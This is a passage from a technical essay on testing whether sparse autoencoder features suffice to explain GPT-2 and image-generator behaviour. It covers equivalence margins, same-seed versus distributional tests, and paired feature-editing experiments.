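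Deshpande therefore spliced each SAE into GPT-2 and measured the KL divergence of the spliced model's predictions from the original's. Deshpande then divided this by the same divergence for an ordinary SAE trained alongside it. The measure, the sample size and a margin of 1.01 were fixed before Deshpande opened the test text. To pass, the upper end of the ratio's 95 per cent interval had to fall below 1.01 in all three runs. On 2,048 passages of web text, the upper ends were 0.993, 0.977 and 0.980, so the SAEs passed.

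The new SAEs did worse on a task where the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John". The original GPT-2 was right on 99.66 per cent of 2,048 such prompts. Accuracy with the new SAEs was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with the ordinary ones, and the interval excluded zero in every run. A small loss on one kind of sentence can fail to show up in an average over web text.

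This experiment compared the new SAEs with ordinary ones, so passing means that the new SAEs damage GPT-2's predictions no more than the ordinary ones do, within a margin of 1 per cent. Predictions made with either kind could still be far from the original model's. To test whether features suffice, we have to apply the margin to the distance from the original model, as in the image example.

A researcher studying an image generator could also set separate margins for groups of prompts, such as those that ask for a specific number of objects or for legible writing. If the splice has to pass in every group, the researcher does not need to correct for the number of tests, because the chance of wrongly passing a splice that exceeds a margin remains at most 5 per cent. However, a good splice becomes more likely to fail in at least one group.

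Fixing a margin also means accepting that the result may be inconclusive. In another comparison, Deshpande had required the rival methods' reconstruction error to fall within a set range. None of the five settings did, so Deshpande left the comparison unresolved instead of widening the range.

### Reading the four outcomes

If a splice passes both the same-seed and the distribution-level test, the features suffice for individual images and for the range of images, on these prompts and within these margins. If it fails both, the reconstruction has changed what the model can produce or how often. The kernel distance can help locate the change, since it can also indicate where two distributions differ, as *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) notes. For any image $a$, one computes

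$$w(a)=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,\text{original})-\mathbb{E}\,k(a,\text{spliced}).$$

Images with a large positive $w$ resemble images the spliced model now generates too rarely, and those with a large negative $w$ resemble images it now generates too often.

The splice in the example fails the seed-by-seed test, with a score of 0.70, but passes the distribution test. Either the SAE has lost information that ties a seed to its image, such as where the dog stands, and the later layers fill in something equally plausible, or the generator amplifies any small error until the image changes, in which case no realistic reconstruction could have passed the seed-by-seed test.

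To separate these explanations, a researcher can remove the error term gradually by feeding the later layers $h-\lambda\varepsilon$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0 (the original activation) to 1 (the full splice), and then repeat this with random errors of the same size, as in the control for language models. Suppose the SAE's error scores 0.12 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.70 at $\lambda=1$. If random errors score 0.02 and 0.20, the SAE has lost something specific, and adding back parts of its error term could show which part restores the image. If random errors score 0.11 and 0.68, the generator is sensitive to errors in general. The measurement at $\lambda=0.1$ matters because larger errors may push both scores close to the ceiling.

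Conversely, a splice can pass the same-seed test but fail the distributional test if it shifts every output slightly in the same direction. Suppose the brightness of images for one prompt varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the splice darkens each image by about 1 unit. Two images from different seeds differ by 11.3 units on average, so the normalised score for brightness is only about 0.09. But averaging over many images does not remove the shift. With 5,000 images from each model, the standard error of the difference in mean brightness is 0.2 units, so a 1-unit shift is five standard errors. If the researcher had set a tolerance of 0.5 units for the change in the mean, the splice would fail the distributional test. This does not conflict with the coupling inequality, because the two tests have different tolerances.

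Shared seeds are the most efficient way to find such a shift, provided that one averages signed differences. LPIPS is never negative, so it shows that an image changed but not whether it became darker. If the darkening varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, 20 same-seed pairs measure the mean shift as precisely as 16,000 images from each model with independent seeds.

### Editing the same feature in both models

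None of these comparisons shows that the original model uses the features. For that, one edits a feature in both models and measures the effect of the edit in each. Let $m$ be a property of the image, such as a classifier's probability that it shows a terrier, and let $s_if_i$ be the terrier feature's contribution to the reconstruction. Removing it has the effects

$$\Delta=m(h-s_if_i)-m(h),\qquad \hat\Delta=m(\hat h-s_if_i)-m(\hat h),$$

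where $m(h)$ is the value when the later layers receive $h$. Each effect has its own baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) likewise measures feature edits in a text model against a run that encodes and decodes without an edit. Otherwise, $\hat\Delta$ would include the loss of the error term.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that removing the feature lowers the probability of a terrier by 0.52 in the original and by 0.55 in the spliced model, while removing a random direction of the same length lowers it by 0.02 in both. The researcher needs to rule out a large difference between the two models' effects in either direction, using two one-sided tests. This is equivalent to checking whether a 90 per cent interval lies within the margins. If the interval for $\hat\Delta-\Delta$ runs from −0.08 to 0.02 and the margins are ±0.10,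 the feature passes. If the original's probability had fallen by only 0.06, the feature would matter in the spliced model, but the original could still get the breed from somewhere else, such as the error term.

The edit needs an exact description because a feature's effect is defined only for a particular intervention, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains. A feature strongly associated with a behaviour need not have a large effect on it. For an image generator, the description must state how much of the feature to remove, at which positions and in which denoising steps. The sign matters too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a learned feature that pointed the opposite way from the true one. Steering along it in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because a later step cut off negative values.

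Comparing the effects seed by seed is also worthwhile. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. Two models could therefore have the same average effect but respond on different seeds.

The two models are more likely to agree when the edit is made at the splice itself. Their later layers are the same, so if $\hat h$ is close to $h$, they will usually respond to the same edit in nearly the same way. A harder test changes an activation in an earlier block and lets the SAE encode the result. This would reveal an encoder that reads the breed from a coordinate the original model doesn't use.

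*Circuit Tracing*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, includes a test of this harder kind for a text model and a replacement built from sparse features. The researchers made the same edits to both models and compared how each model's activations changed from its unedited run. They added the reconstruction errors back as constants and froze the attention patterns in both models, so the two agreed exactly before the edit. One layer after the edit, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the changes could be much less accurate than their directions. Discrepancies might grow less in a spliced generator because the layers after the splice are the original ones, but repeated denoising steps could offset that advantage.

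### How strict should the test be?

The best argument for same-seed matching is that it tests the explanation against each individual output. Critics can reply that this is too strict where sampling is chaotic, as it often is in token models. This problem can be detected from the noise floor, which is the difference between two runs of the original on the same seeds. If the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.62, that leaves a range of only 0.07 in which to measure the splice. But the objection applies only to finished outputs, not to next predictions from a shared prefix or half-denoised image.

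One argument for distribution matching is that a generator learns a distribution of outputs, and which seed produces each output may be an accident. A user who asks for a dog usually doesn't care which noise produces a terrier. The weakness of this standard is that different mechanisms can produce the same distribution.

In a note he describes as very preliminary, Olah gives an example small enough to check by hand. The original model returns the absolute value of each input. The point $p=(1,1,1,0,\dots)$ appears in the training data far more often than it would by chance. A sparse replacement trained on these data learned a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, although the original treats $p$ like any other input. Suppose this feature computes $p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$. Its output is correct at $x=p$. But if the first input falls to 0.5, the original's first three outputs are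 $(0.5,1,1)$, while the feature alone gives $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$.

Same-seed matching has the same weakness, because the replacement is right whenever the input is exactly $p$. Only changing an input reveals the difference. Olah proposes building such changes into training by penalizing differences between the derivatives of the original and the replacement, which removed the memorized feature in the toy model. He does not recommend matching derivatives exactly in real networks, where several features may share the same neurons and blur the derivatives. For the same reason, an intervention test should also allow some mismatch.
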